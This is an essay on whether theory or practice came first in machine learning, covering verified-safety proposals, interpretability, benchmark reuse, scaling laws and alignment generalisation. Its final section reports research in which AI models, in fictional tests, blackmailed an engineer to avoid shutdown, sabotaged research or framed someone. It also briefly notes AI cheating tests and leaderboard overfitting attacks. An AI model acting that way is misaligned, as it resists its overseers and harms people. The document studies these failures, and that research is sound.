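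Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because software is much easier to specify than human welfare. Formal verification has also worked there before. In an earlier American military research programme, formally verified components, including the operating-system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter. But verifying a firewall does not guarantee anything about the AI systems on either side of it. The current programme now aims to use AI systems to prove the safety of other things, whereas it previously aimed to prove that AI systems themselves were safe.

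Many specialists would fund other research before proofs of safety. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts to rate research areas by importance and by what $10 million could achieve in two years. Practical evaluation and monitoring ranked above theoretical work, and six of the ten highest-ranked areas concerned better tests for dangerous capabilities. The ranking is weak evidence, though, because the top five areas received only three to nine ratings each, and the two-year horizon disadvantages long-term theory.

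### The Scientist AI design

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training the world model itself and using it as a safety check. The proposed system, Scientist AI, is still a design, and some of its most important parts, such as the program that prepares the training data, exist only as lists of requirements.

The proposal centers on a predictor, $Q$, which answers questions with probabilities. $Q$ is trained to match the ideal Bayesian posterior, $P$, which is the set of probabilities a perfect reasoner would reach by starting with a broad range of possible explanations of the world and giving more weight to those that fit the data better. "Honest" in the title means that $Q$ gives probabilities close to $P$, whatever effect its answers have.

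The design aims to keep the predictor from acquiring goals of its own, partly by training it on data that separate facts from claims. For example, a statement that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society published this statement in 2025. The predictor then has to explain why people say things, which should make it less likely to imitate them.

The other feature is that training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail could start a run on the bank, so rewarding forecasts for coming true would encourage the predictor to cause bank failures. Bengio and colleagues would train it only on a fixed set of existing data, so it can predict the effects of its own forecasts without gaining anything from them. This excludes RLHF and most other reinforcement learning, so the theorem does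 not apply to today's leading language models.

A guardrail checks each answer before release. Designers choose a harmful event $H$, and the predictor estimates how much releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of $H$, compared with giving no answer. (The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.) If the increase reaches a threshold $\alpha$, the system withholds the answer.

### The limit result

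Let $a(Q)$ be the total increase in the log-odds of $H$ from using predictor $Q$ with its guardrail, compared with never answering anything, or zero if there is no increase. Let $Q_t$ be the predictor after $t$ steps of training, and let $A$ be the largest total increase the designers will accept. The simplest safety result is

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}a(Q_t)=a(P)\le A$$

With enough computation, the predictor approaches the ideal posterior $P$, so the guarded system becomes as safe as one whose guardrail uses $P$. This result assumes that the predictor does approach $P$ and that a guardrail based on $P$ is safe enough.

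Even if both are true, "safe" has a restricted meaning here, because $a$ measures risk according to $P$. If the training data contain no evidence of a hazard, the ideal posterior does not reflect it and the theorem does not cover it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether the data would contain enough information about the hazards that matter.

Bengio and colleagues offer only informal arguments for the accuracy assumption and leave experiments to future work. The assumption concerns the difference between two probabilities, while the guardrail uses log-odds, and for rare disasters a small difference in probability can be a large difference in log-odds. Suppose releasing an answer raises the ideal probability of a catastrophe from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. A predictor that gives one in 100,000 in both cases is wrong by less than 0.001, but it misses a hundredfold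 increase in risk. Further training would eventually remove this error, but only in a limit that no real system reaches.

Researchers could test part of this assumption today. They can compare a predictor's probabilities with known outcomes, and check that its answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation and that it distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X". On toy problems they can compute $P$ exactly and measure how far the predictor's probabilities are from it. They can't do this for most real-world questions, because nobody can compute $P$ for them.

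The guardrail assumption is also doubtful, because the guardrail checks answers one at a time and many small permitted risks can add up. If 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases accumulate, the probability of harm rises from one in a million to about 2%. A developer could divide the total allowance $A$ among a fixed number of answers, but would first have to show how the separate risks combine. Simulations could test this in small artificial worlds, but they could not test whether the real posterior accounts for the hazards of a real deployment.

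Someone also has to choose $H$. Bengio and colleagues write that defining harm well enough to withstand optimization "would, on its own, arguably already solve the alignment problem". They think an imperfect definition will do, because $H$ is used only in the guardrail and the analysis, never as a training goal. Keeping $H$ out of training removes one source of pressure on the definition, but the guardrail still cannot block harms that the definition omits.

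### Safety at every step of training

A predictor could be dangerous partway through training even if it would eventually become safe. The main theorem addresses this by sorting predictors into bands with nearly equal training loss. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are still random. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which training raises the dangerous share within a band. At every step of training,

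$$\Pr[Q_t\text{ is dangerous}]\le C\,R$$

If at most one in a billion predictors in each band is dangerous at the start, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. The proof adds up the bands. Bengio and colleagues call the theorem "algebraic", assuming $C$ exists.

The theorem only requires $C$ to be finite, which is not enough to make the bound useful. Suppose one in a trillion predictors in each band is dangerous at the start, and training produces a dangerous one half the time. Then $C$ is 500 billion, and the theorem correctly gives a bound of 50%. The case for safety therefore depends on informal arguments that both $C$ and the initial fraction of dangerous predictors are small.

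The argument for $R$ is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical replies per user. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$. They use this number only as an illustration and do not assume independence in the theorem.

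The errors are probably far from independent, however, because neural networks generalize mistakes as well as knowledge. If one predictor in 1,000 underestimates the harm of flattery in every conversation, the dangerous share of predictors could be close to one in 1,000. That predictor's errors would be coordinated without any plan, because they have the same cause. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a systematic error would be dangerous, but they expect it to be rare and think training would penalize it.

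For $C$, the argument is that training gets no signal about which predictors would cause harm, so it should not favor them. Trained predictors would then be similar to random ones with the same loss. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues' experiment with randomly drawn networks gives this idea some support, but it compared average accuracy, not rates of rare failures.

Tests could refute these claims but not confirm them. Researchers could train many small networks and search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses, or check whether gradients and curvature predict which networks are dangerous. Finding many dangerous networks would show that $R$ or $C$ is large, but finding none would prove little about a share as small as one in a billion. Random networks almost never have a low loss, so sampling them gives hardly any information about the low-loss bands where a finished predictor would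 be. Readers who doubt that $C$ is small can still use the limit result, which doesn't assume this.

### Undecidability

Some critics think mathematics rules out proofs of AI safety. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) relies on several impossibility theorems, including Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice proved in 1953. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

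No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever open a certain valve. If a checker could do this, it could also determine whether any program ever finishes. Given a program that has nothing to do with the valve, someone could write a new one that runs it and then opens the valve. The new program would open the valve only if the original finished, so checking the new program would show whether the original finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

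The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but it still allows a proof for a particular program designed to be provable. For example, it is easy to prove that a program never opens the valve if it always keeps the valve closed. As with Adam's counterexamples, the order of choices matters, because an engineer can choose the program and its proof together. A verifier can also reject every program it fails to prove safe, which means it will reject some safe programs but never approve an unsafe one.

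Gumbau Mezquita concedes that a single fixed system can be verified at one moment. But he argues that a truly general AI would modify itself, and that no algorithm can decide for every such system whether the next change preserves its safety. Engineers could, however, design a system that installs only changes that come with a proof of safety. He thinks such restrictions sacrifice generality, since the system would have to refuse some harmless improvements. That may be a serious limitation, but it does not make verified self-improvement impossible.

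Another reply relies on real computers being finite. Gumbau Mezquita reports a 2025 proposal by Melo and colleagues to allow only finite systems that always halt, which someone could in principle check exhaustively. He objects that the check may be infeasible, and in general he is right. A program with 300 bits of input has about $2\times10^{90}$ possible inputs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But a proof need not test each input separately. For example, the proof that binary search is correct uses the program's structure to cover every sorted list.

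Neural networks are hard to verify in practice because nothing in their training gives them a structure that a proof could use in this way. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest checking a network's outputs instead of the network itself, or replacing the network with ordinary code where possible. Rice's theorem does not explain the difficulty, since it would still hold if neural networks were easy to verify.

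### AI-written proofs

For decades, proofs of software took so much expert labor that few companies could afford them. AI is changing this quickly. Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that its model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines.

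Nobody has to read those lines or trust the model that wrote them, because a much smaller program can check them. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code. In the 2025 interview with ARIA, Dalrymple said that a proof checker is harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. Checkers can have bugs, as the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem showed, but a few hundred lines are far easier to inspect than 180 million.

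AI is therefore removing the bottleneck in proving. It has helped less with world models and specifications, but these libraries needed little help with either, because processors follow documented rules and security engineers already know how to state many of the properties they want. Even in computing, the world model can be incomplete. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers broke by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware.

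One way to avoid writing a new specification is to prove that a program behaves exactly like an existing one. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes an AI agent called Aristotle that did this for a faster version of an arithmetic library, after fixing bugs in the code. However, any mistakes left in the original carry over to the new version. The method also can't be used for an AI system meant to do something no existing program does.

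Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must then examine carefully. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could help with this too, by proposing specifications, criticizing them and finding cases where two candidates conflict. For the water tank, it might point out that the specification allows the tank to run dry. The owner would still have to decide whether that is acceptable, because a proof checker would accept a valid proof whether or not the specification allowed it.

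## How often practice came first: a comparison across techniques

Nobody appears to have counted how often machine learning techniques worked before anyone could explain them. The nearest figures come from *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which used a language model to sort papers from five leading AI conferences and found that the share of theoretical papers fell from 10% in 2014 to 6% in 2024. The share fell because experimental work grew much faster, not because theorists published less. These figures don't show whether practice or theory came first, since one theorem can lead to hundreds of experiments.

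Nguyen (2026) writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that successful results in AI usually come from experiments rather than from confirming a prediction, whereas many earlier methods had a mathematical foundation. This is a plausible impression, but it isn't based on a count.

### What makes counting hard

How often practice came first depends on what counts as theory. Residual connections, for example, make a block of layers output $x+f(x)$ instead of $f(x)$. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues used them to train networks with 152 layers. Vanishing gradients had long been a problem in very deep networks. If each of 50 layers halves the gradient as it passes back, less than one part in $10^{15}$ is left. The added $x$ gives the gradient a path along which it does not shrink.

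In the interviews published as *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), Kyunghyun Cho credits theory for the shortcut connections used in residual networks. In his account, researchers identified vanishing gradients in the early 1990s, studied them for a decade, and arrived at shortcuts as the remedy. But He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause of the problem they had solved, because batch normalization already kept the gradients at a healthy size. Cho may be right that the idea came from theory, even if his explanation of why it works is wrong.

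Researchers also disagree about how much theory there is. In the same interviews, Andrew Gordon Wilson says that most of deep learning's supposed mysteries are understood, while Zachary Lipton says that theory has not caught up even with the deep learning of 2014. Preetum Nakkiran counts engineers' reliable hunches about design choices as partial understanding. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) separates narrow hypotheses about one odd phenomenon from broad theories that apply elsewhere. It points out that double descent rarely appears in practical systems, so a correct explanation of it may not help engineers.

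The choice of techniques can also skew the comparison. *Topic Space Trajectories* (2020), which traces topics through decades of machine learning papers, finds that methods usually become popular after beating a benchmark by a wide margin. A list of popular methods is therefore a list of successes, and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, notes that researchers underreport negative results. If engineers try 1,000 hunches and 1% of them work, while theorists derive 20 methods and 25% of those work, practice accounts for ten of the fifteen successes, even though a derived method was 25 times as likely to work.

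### Eighteen techniques

In the table below, theory came first if researchers derived the technique from mathematics they already had. Practice came first if they built it from intuition, analogy or trial and error, even if they had a reason in mind. Some of the techniques need a short introduction:

- Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words of similar meaning.
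- Distillation trains a small model to copy the outputs of a larger one.
- Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step.
- Support vector machines separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them.
- μP is a set of rules for adjusting learning rates and starting weights to a network's width, the number of units in each layer.

| Technique | First effective use | First explanation or theory | Standing in 2026 |
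|---|---|---|---|
| **Practice first** | | | |
| Distillation | 2006 | The large model's probabilities show which classes are alike (2015) | Partial; a student can beat a teacher of its own size |
| Large neural networks | 2012 | Training reaches only simple networks | Refuted in that form (2016); newer accounts incomplete |
| Dropout | 2012 | Units learn not to rely on one another (2012) | Partial; several rival accounts |
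| Word embeddings | 2013 | Words in similar contexts have similar meanings (1950s) | Accepted; a 2014 proof covers an idealized case |
| Attention | 2014 | A translator need not squeeze a sentence into one fixed list of numbers (2014) | Accepted for translation; transformers' wider success only partly explained |
| Adam | 2014 | Convergence theorem (2014) | Theorem false (2018); newer ones cover suitable settings |
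| Batch normalization | 2015 | Internal covariate shift (2015) | Contradicted (2018); its successor is in dispute |
| Residual connections | 2015 | Blocks find small corrections easier to learn (2015) | Partial; several rival accounts |
| RLHF | 2017 | A reward model can stand in for human judgment (2017) | Partial; most theorems date from 2023 on |
| **Theory first** | | | |
| Support vector machines | 1992 | Capacity theory (1960s and 1970s) | Theorems hold; bounds often loose |
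| Boosting | 1996 | Proof that weak rules can combine into an accurate one (1990) | Proof holds; account of accuracy on new data revised |
| Random features | 2007 | Bochner's theorem (1930s) | Holds |
| DP-SGD | 2016 | Differential privacy (2006) | Holds; code sometimes departs from it |
| Randomized smoothing | 2019 | Differential privacy (2006) | Holds for small changes, apart from rounding errors |
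| Diffusion models | 2020 | Derivation from statistical physics (2015) | Derivation holds; originality of the images only partly explained |
| μP | 2022 | Analysis of infinitely wide networks (2021) | Works; theory does not fully explain how well |
| **No established use** | | | |
| Debate | None | Complexity theorem (2018) | Theorem holds; later versions need stable arguments |
| Guaranteed safe AI | None for general-purpose systems | Framework (2024) | Proofs for narrow software only |

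Practice came first for nine of these techniques and theory for seven, but a different selection could easily reverse the majority, so these counts don't estimate how often either happens. All the listed techniques that are in use are well known. Several, such as batch normalization and Adam, are on the list because their first explanation failed, and others, such as random features and μP, are there because theory came first.

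The answer depends just as much on what counts as theory. If any stated reason counts, theory came first almost every time, because inventors nearly always have a reason. If theory has to establish in advance the property that users want, it came first only for random features, DP-SGD and randomized smoothing. The mathematics behind the other four theory-led techniques was sound but left out something important.

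Support vector machines look for a wide gap between classes, and theory provided a strong reason to do so. If every input has length at most $R$ and lies at least $\gamma$ from the boundary, the capacity of these classifiers is at most about $R^2/\gamma^2+1$, however many dimensions the data have. When $R$ is ten times $\gamma$, that limit is about 101. But Lipton argues that people remember such methods as better understood than they were. The methods relied on features that engineers designed by hand, such as measurements of edges in an image, and no theory explained which features would work.

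Diffusion models also needed more than their theory. They were derived five years before they produced impressive pictures, and Jonathan Ho and colleagues got those pictures partly by dropping weights that the theory had put into the training loss. A network that minimized the loss perfectly would only reproduce its training images. Simon and colleagues describe recent progress in explaining why real networks generate new ones. If we assume that a network works mainly on small regions of an image, we can accurately predict what it generates.

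Whether the first explanations held up is more informative than whether practice or theory came first. In the practice-led group, three of the first explanations failed, four are incomplete and two are still broadly accepted. None of the founding theorems in the theory-led group has turned out to be false, though people drew wrong conclusions from some of them, as they did from the early bound for boosting.

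### The information bottleneck

General explanations of deep learning have had a similar record. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby proposed one based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. In the small networks they studied, layers first gained information about the label, then slowly lost information about the input. They argued that this compression made the networks generalize, and that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent caused it. Andrew Saxe and colleagues found in 2018 that none of these claims held in general. Networks with S-shaped $\tanh$ units compressed, but networks with the more common $\max(0,z)$ units mostly did not, yet still generalized. Full-batch gradient descent also produced compression, so the randomness was not needed.

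Much of the effect arose because researchers measured information by sorting each unit's outputs into bins. With 30 bins between $-1$ and $1$, a $\tanh$ unit that receives 3 on one image and 5 on another outputs 0.995 and 0.9999. Both fall into the top bin, so the unit seems to have lost the difference between the images. As the weights grow during training, more outputs fall into the top and bottom bins. A $\max(0,z)$ unit would output 3 and 5, preserving the difference. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that better estimates show compression in networks with such units as well. Simon and colleagues still expect some account of learning as compression to hold.

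### Superposition and the return to neurons

A newer dispute is about neurons, another name for a network's units. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described an image classifier neuron that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition became the leading explanation for such neurons. It is the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons. This is possible because a high-dimensional space has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks meant to separate the mixed concepts.

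*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the circuit that first suggested superposition, in which a car concept seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. No later neuron turned out to read that combination. At least 99% of the neurons in the same classifier's last layer were easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to its architecture, compared with almost none before, with no change in size or training data. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. A 2023 OpenAI project had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an earlier model.

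Two papers from November 2026 support part of this view. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations studied in another Qwen model raised its loss by only 2.9%. Short written descriptions of neurons distinguished passages that make a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but it adds the word "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

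This is good evidence that neurons are more readable than most researchers believed, but it doesn't rule out superposition. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons mix unrelated concepts. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if the loss may rise by at most 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Someone who understood each neuron would still have to work out what hundreds of thousands of them do together.

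Neurons already have some practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained for the task.

### Whether a theory of deep learning is coming

Simon and colleagues concede that theory has little influence on daily practice but argue that a predictive science, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. Like the physics of gases, it would predict overall quantities without describing most of the individual parts. Their evidence includes simplified networks whose training has an exact mathematical solution, and regularities that recur across very different systems. For example, diffusion models with different architectures produce nearly identical images from the same random noise.

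μP is a practical example of theory coming first. A hidden unit adds up $n$ weighted inputs, where $n$ is the width of the layer before it. Engineers scale the random starting weights so that this total has about the same size at any width. But the Adam optimizer moves every weight by about the learning rate, $\eta$, and these changes reinforce one another, so a single step changes the total by about $\eta n$. In a network 100 times as wide, the same learning rate has 100 times the effect. μP therefore divides the hidden layers' learning rate by the width. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The result beat the published model of that size, and the tuning used only 7% as much compute as the training run.

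The full theory behind μP describes infinitely wide networks. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain why the best settings stabilize so quickly at the widths people use. A sceptic can add that the argument above is only a few lines long, so engineers might have found the rule by experiment.

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) takes the most pessimistic view, arguing that for complex systems such as language models "practice necessarily precedes theory" and may stay ahead permanently. μP is a counterexample to "necessarily", but a modest one, because it concerns how to train a model and not what the model will be able to do. Diaz-Rodriguez complains more narrowly that theorems about idealized networks rarely yield predictions anyone could test on real ones. Lipton thinks practice is also becoming harder to explain, because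 developers now combine web-scale data, human feedback and ready-made components in ways that are especially hard to analyse.

Simon and colleagues reply that large, successful networks are recent, and that researchers can record every weight and gradient in them, which few sciences can match. They don't expect a complete account of language models soon, but think theories of small parts can already help. They also address the objection that AI will understand itself before people do, answering that progress will probably come from people working with AI. The recent proof of AdaBoost's worst-case error grew out of exchanges with ChatGPT, which fits that forecast but also shows that AI can already do much of the work.

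Some of their claims could be proved wrong. They suggest that practical networks approximate infinitely large ones, and that being finite generally makes a network worse, though it needs less compute. This would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that nothing else could provide. They also list ten open problems that they expect theorists to solve within a decade, including why Adam outperforms plain gradient descent on language models and why sharpness rises during training at all.

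## What success in practice is evidence for

Most confidence in today's AI systems comes from experience, because few theorems about them guarantee anything their users want. When people say a method works, they usually mean it has done well on the tests they gave it. That record supports some conclusions much better than others, and researchers have measured the difference in two cases from ordinary machine learning.

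### Reused test sets

A test score is a reliable estimate of accuracy on new data only if nobody used the test examples to choose the model. Researchers routinely break this condition by trying a design, checking its test score, keeping the changes that raised it and trying again. With ImageNet, they usually do this on the same images they use to report results because, as *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes, the official test labels are often unavailable.

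In theory, repeated scoring on the same test can produce misleading results. Suppose a two-class test has 10,000 examples, and a competitor submits 1,000 sets of random answers. By luck, some score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. The competitor reverses the answers in the low-scoring sets and takes a majority vote of all 1,000. The vote scores about 60% on the test, though its accuracy on new examples is still 50%. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind in 2015.

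In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured how much harm almost ten years of reusing the same test sets had done. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed each class. All the existing models they tested did worse on the new images.

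| Test | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | Best network | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

*Results from Recht and colleagues. "Best" refers to the original test.*

The ranking of the models hardly changed, however. On CIFAR-10, a model's new accuracy was close to 1.69 times its original accuracy minus 72.7 points, so models that had scored 95% and 90% would now get about 88% and 79%. The five-point lead would grow to more than eight points. On ImageNet, each point of lead became 1.11 points.

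This pattern counts against overfitting to the old test images. If overfitting had caused the drop, later models should have lost the most accuracy, because they had been through more rounds of tuning, but they lost the least. Chance cannot explain the drop either, because with 10,000 images it accounts for about one percentage point. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were probably slightly harder, and they showed that a small change in how images were chosen could have this effect. When they chose images that 73% of the workers had picked on average, ImageNet accuracy was 11.8 points below the original. When they chose images that 93% had picked, it was 2.1 points above. They could not rule out that reuse of the old test images had contributed about the same amount to every model's drop.

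Years of test scores were good evidence about which model was better, but not about how often a model would be right on other photographs from the website that supplied the test images. A developer deciding whether a system is safe enough usually needs to know its error rate.

Reuse also did little harm in other contests. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), whose writers say they were "deeply surprised" by such findings, cites a study of contests on the website Kaggle, where public rankings were a good guide to rankings on hidden data. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) says that study covered over a hundred competitions. Blum and Hardt had suggested a reason. A leaderboard gives away little about its test data if it reveals a score only when a model clearly beats the previous best, and researchers who respond only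 to clear improvements create much the same effect even without such a rule.

That protection may be weaker for language models, which people judge on many criteria at once. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, studied leaderboards whose users can weight the criteria as they like, so many different models can count as the best. With a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with $\log k$, where $k$ is the number of models submitted. Once the number of criteria is around $\log k$, the test set has to grow with $\sqrt{k}$ in the worst case. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles $\log k$ but multiplies $\sqrt{k}$ by ten.

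Allouah and Duchi also attacked snapshots of four language model benchmarks. The attacker's model came first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 95% of trials when the leaderboard showed results on separate tasks, and in 49% when it showed only new records in a single overall score. These attacks were deliberate, and the researchers leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. AI agents that improve themselves by repeated testing may run into it more often than people do. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), one existing method for choosing among an agent's new versions made 71 false promotions even with a test set of 10,000 items.

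### The scaling law for model size

A developer with a fixed computing budget $C$ can train a large model on little data or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that the best number of parameters grows like $C^{0.73}$. By that estimate, a developer with 100 times the computation should make the model 29 times as large and use only 3.5 times as much data. OpenAI chose the size of GPT-3 partly on this basis. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated the exponent at 0.50, so the same developer should increase both model size and data tenfold. They trained a model called Chinchilla accordingly, and it beat larger models trained with a similar amount of computation.

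Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the earlier study went wrong because it did not match the learning rate's decline to the length of each training run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this with more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced the 2020 result as it stood before Kaplan and colleagues applied a correction, when the exponent was even higher, and then changed the experiment one detail at a time.

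| Experiment | Exponent | Fit ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 set-up | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Counting the computation in the last layer | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Also matching the learning rate's decline to each run | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, with no decline | 0.497 | 0.997 |

*Results from Porian and colleagues on the RefinedWeb collection of web text. An $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect fit.*

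Leaving out the last layer had understated the computation by about 10% for the largest models and about 90% for the smallest. The warm-up, a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from a low value, had lasted for 1.57 billion tokens regardless of model size. Small models needed extra data to get through it, which made them seem to need more data than they did and exaggerated how fast the best model size grows. The learning rate's decline made little difference, and the exponent reached 0.50 without it, so Hoffmann and colleagues were wrong about why the old law failed, although their own law was right.

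Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the gap between 0.73 and 0.50 to the way the 2020 study counted parameters, combined with the small size of its models. Their account agrees with the other one about the miscounting and the 2022 exponent, but not about how much the tuning mattered.

The last column of the table shows that the worst exponent came with the best fit. A formula can match every available measurement almost perfectly and still be a poor guide to larger models, because an error in the experiment may change smoothly with size, as the miscounted computation did. Exponents of 0.835 and 0.497 lead to recommended model sizes that differ by a factor of ten over a thousandfold increase in computation.

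### When a good record can be trusted

GPT-3's great success made it hard to see that a smaller model trained on more data would have done better for the same money. No one could have learned this from GPT-3's training loss. Someone had to train the smaller model to find out, just as someone has to run a second optimizer to find out what Adam's users are missing.

Success in practice is most informative when feedback comes quickly, failures are visible, and the conditions of use resemble those of the tests. Image classification met the first two conditions. A researcher who tried a new design had its score within days and could see each mistake by comparing the output with the correct label. Even so, the scores stopped being accurate when the photographs changed slightly. Alignment often does not meet these conditions, although LeCun's examples of devices that came before their theory mostly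 did. A bad telescope, for example, shows a blurred image on the first night.

### How far alignment training carries over

Developers can quickly measure some kinds of misbehavior, such as whether a model helps with a harmful request. They have more trouble finding out what the model would do in situations they have not thought of, where they have to hope that good behavior learned in training carries over.

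Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic had found that its own and other companies' models sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The researchers trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI system resisting very similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15%. Training on examples in which the system also reasoned about its ethics and values reduced the rate to 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

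They then trained on examples less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This worked as well with 3 million tokens of training text as the earlier approach had with 85 million. The model trained to give advice also behaved better on a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call training on cases like the test risky, because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in other situations.

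The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Before training, the researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues think models learn more from the reasons for good behavior than from examples of it. The results fit this view, but the researchers acknowledge that they do not fully understand several of their findings and that a score of zero on their tests does not guarantee good behavior in other situations.

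Other evidence is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about the constitution, and on stories of AI systems behaving well, had benefits that survived later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of a similar technique tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason, and did not carry over to more realistic tests. The two studies used different models and documents, and no theory predicts which difference should matter. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on the documents they had learned from earlier. Training examples that work on one model may therefore teach another model something else.

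In December 2026, Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This summary of one company's experience is less precise than a controlled experiment, but Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

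*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence that trial and error can work. Chen and colleagues had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery, by repeatedly proposing training methods and testing them on public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods outperformed the ideas of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because benchmarks for them already existed, so feedback was fast and failures were visible from the start.

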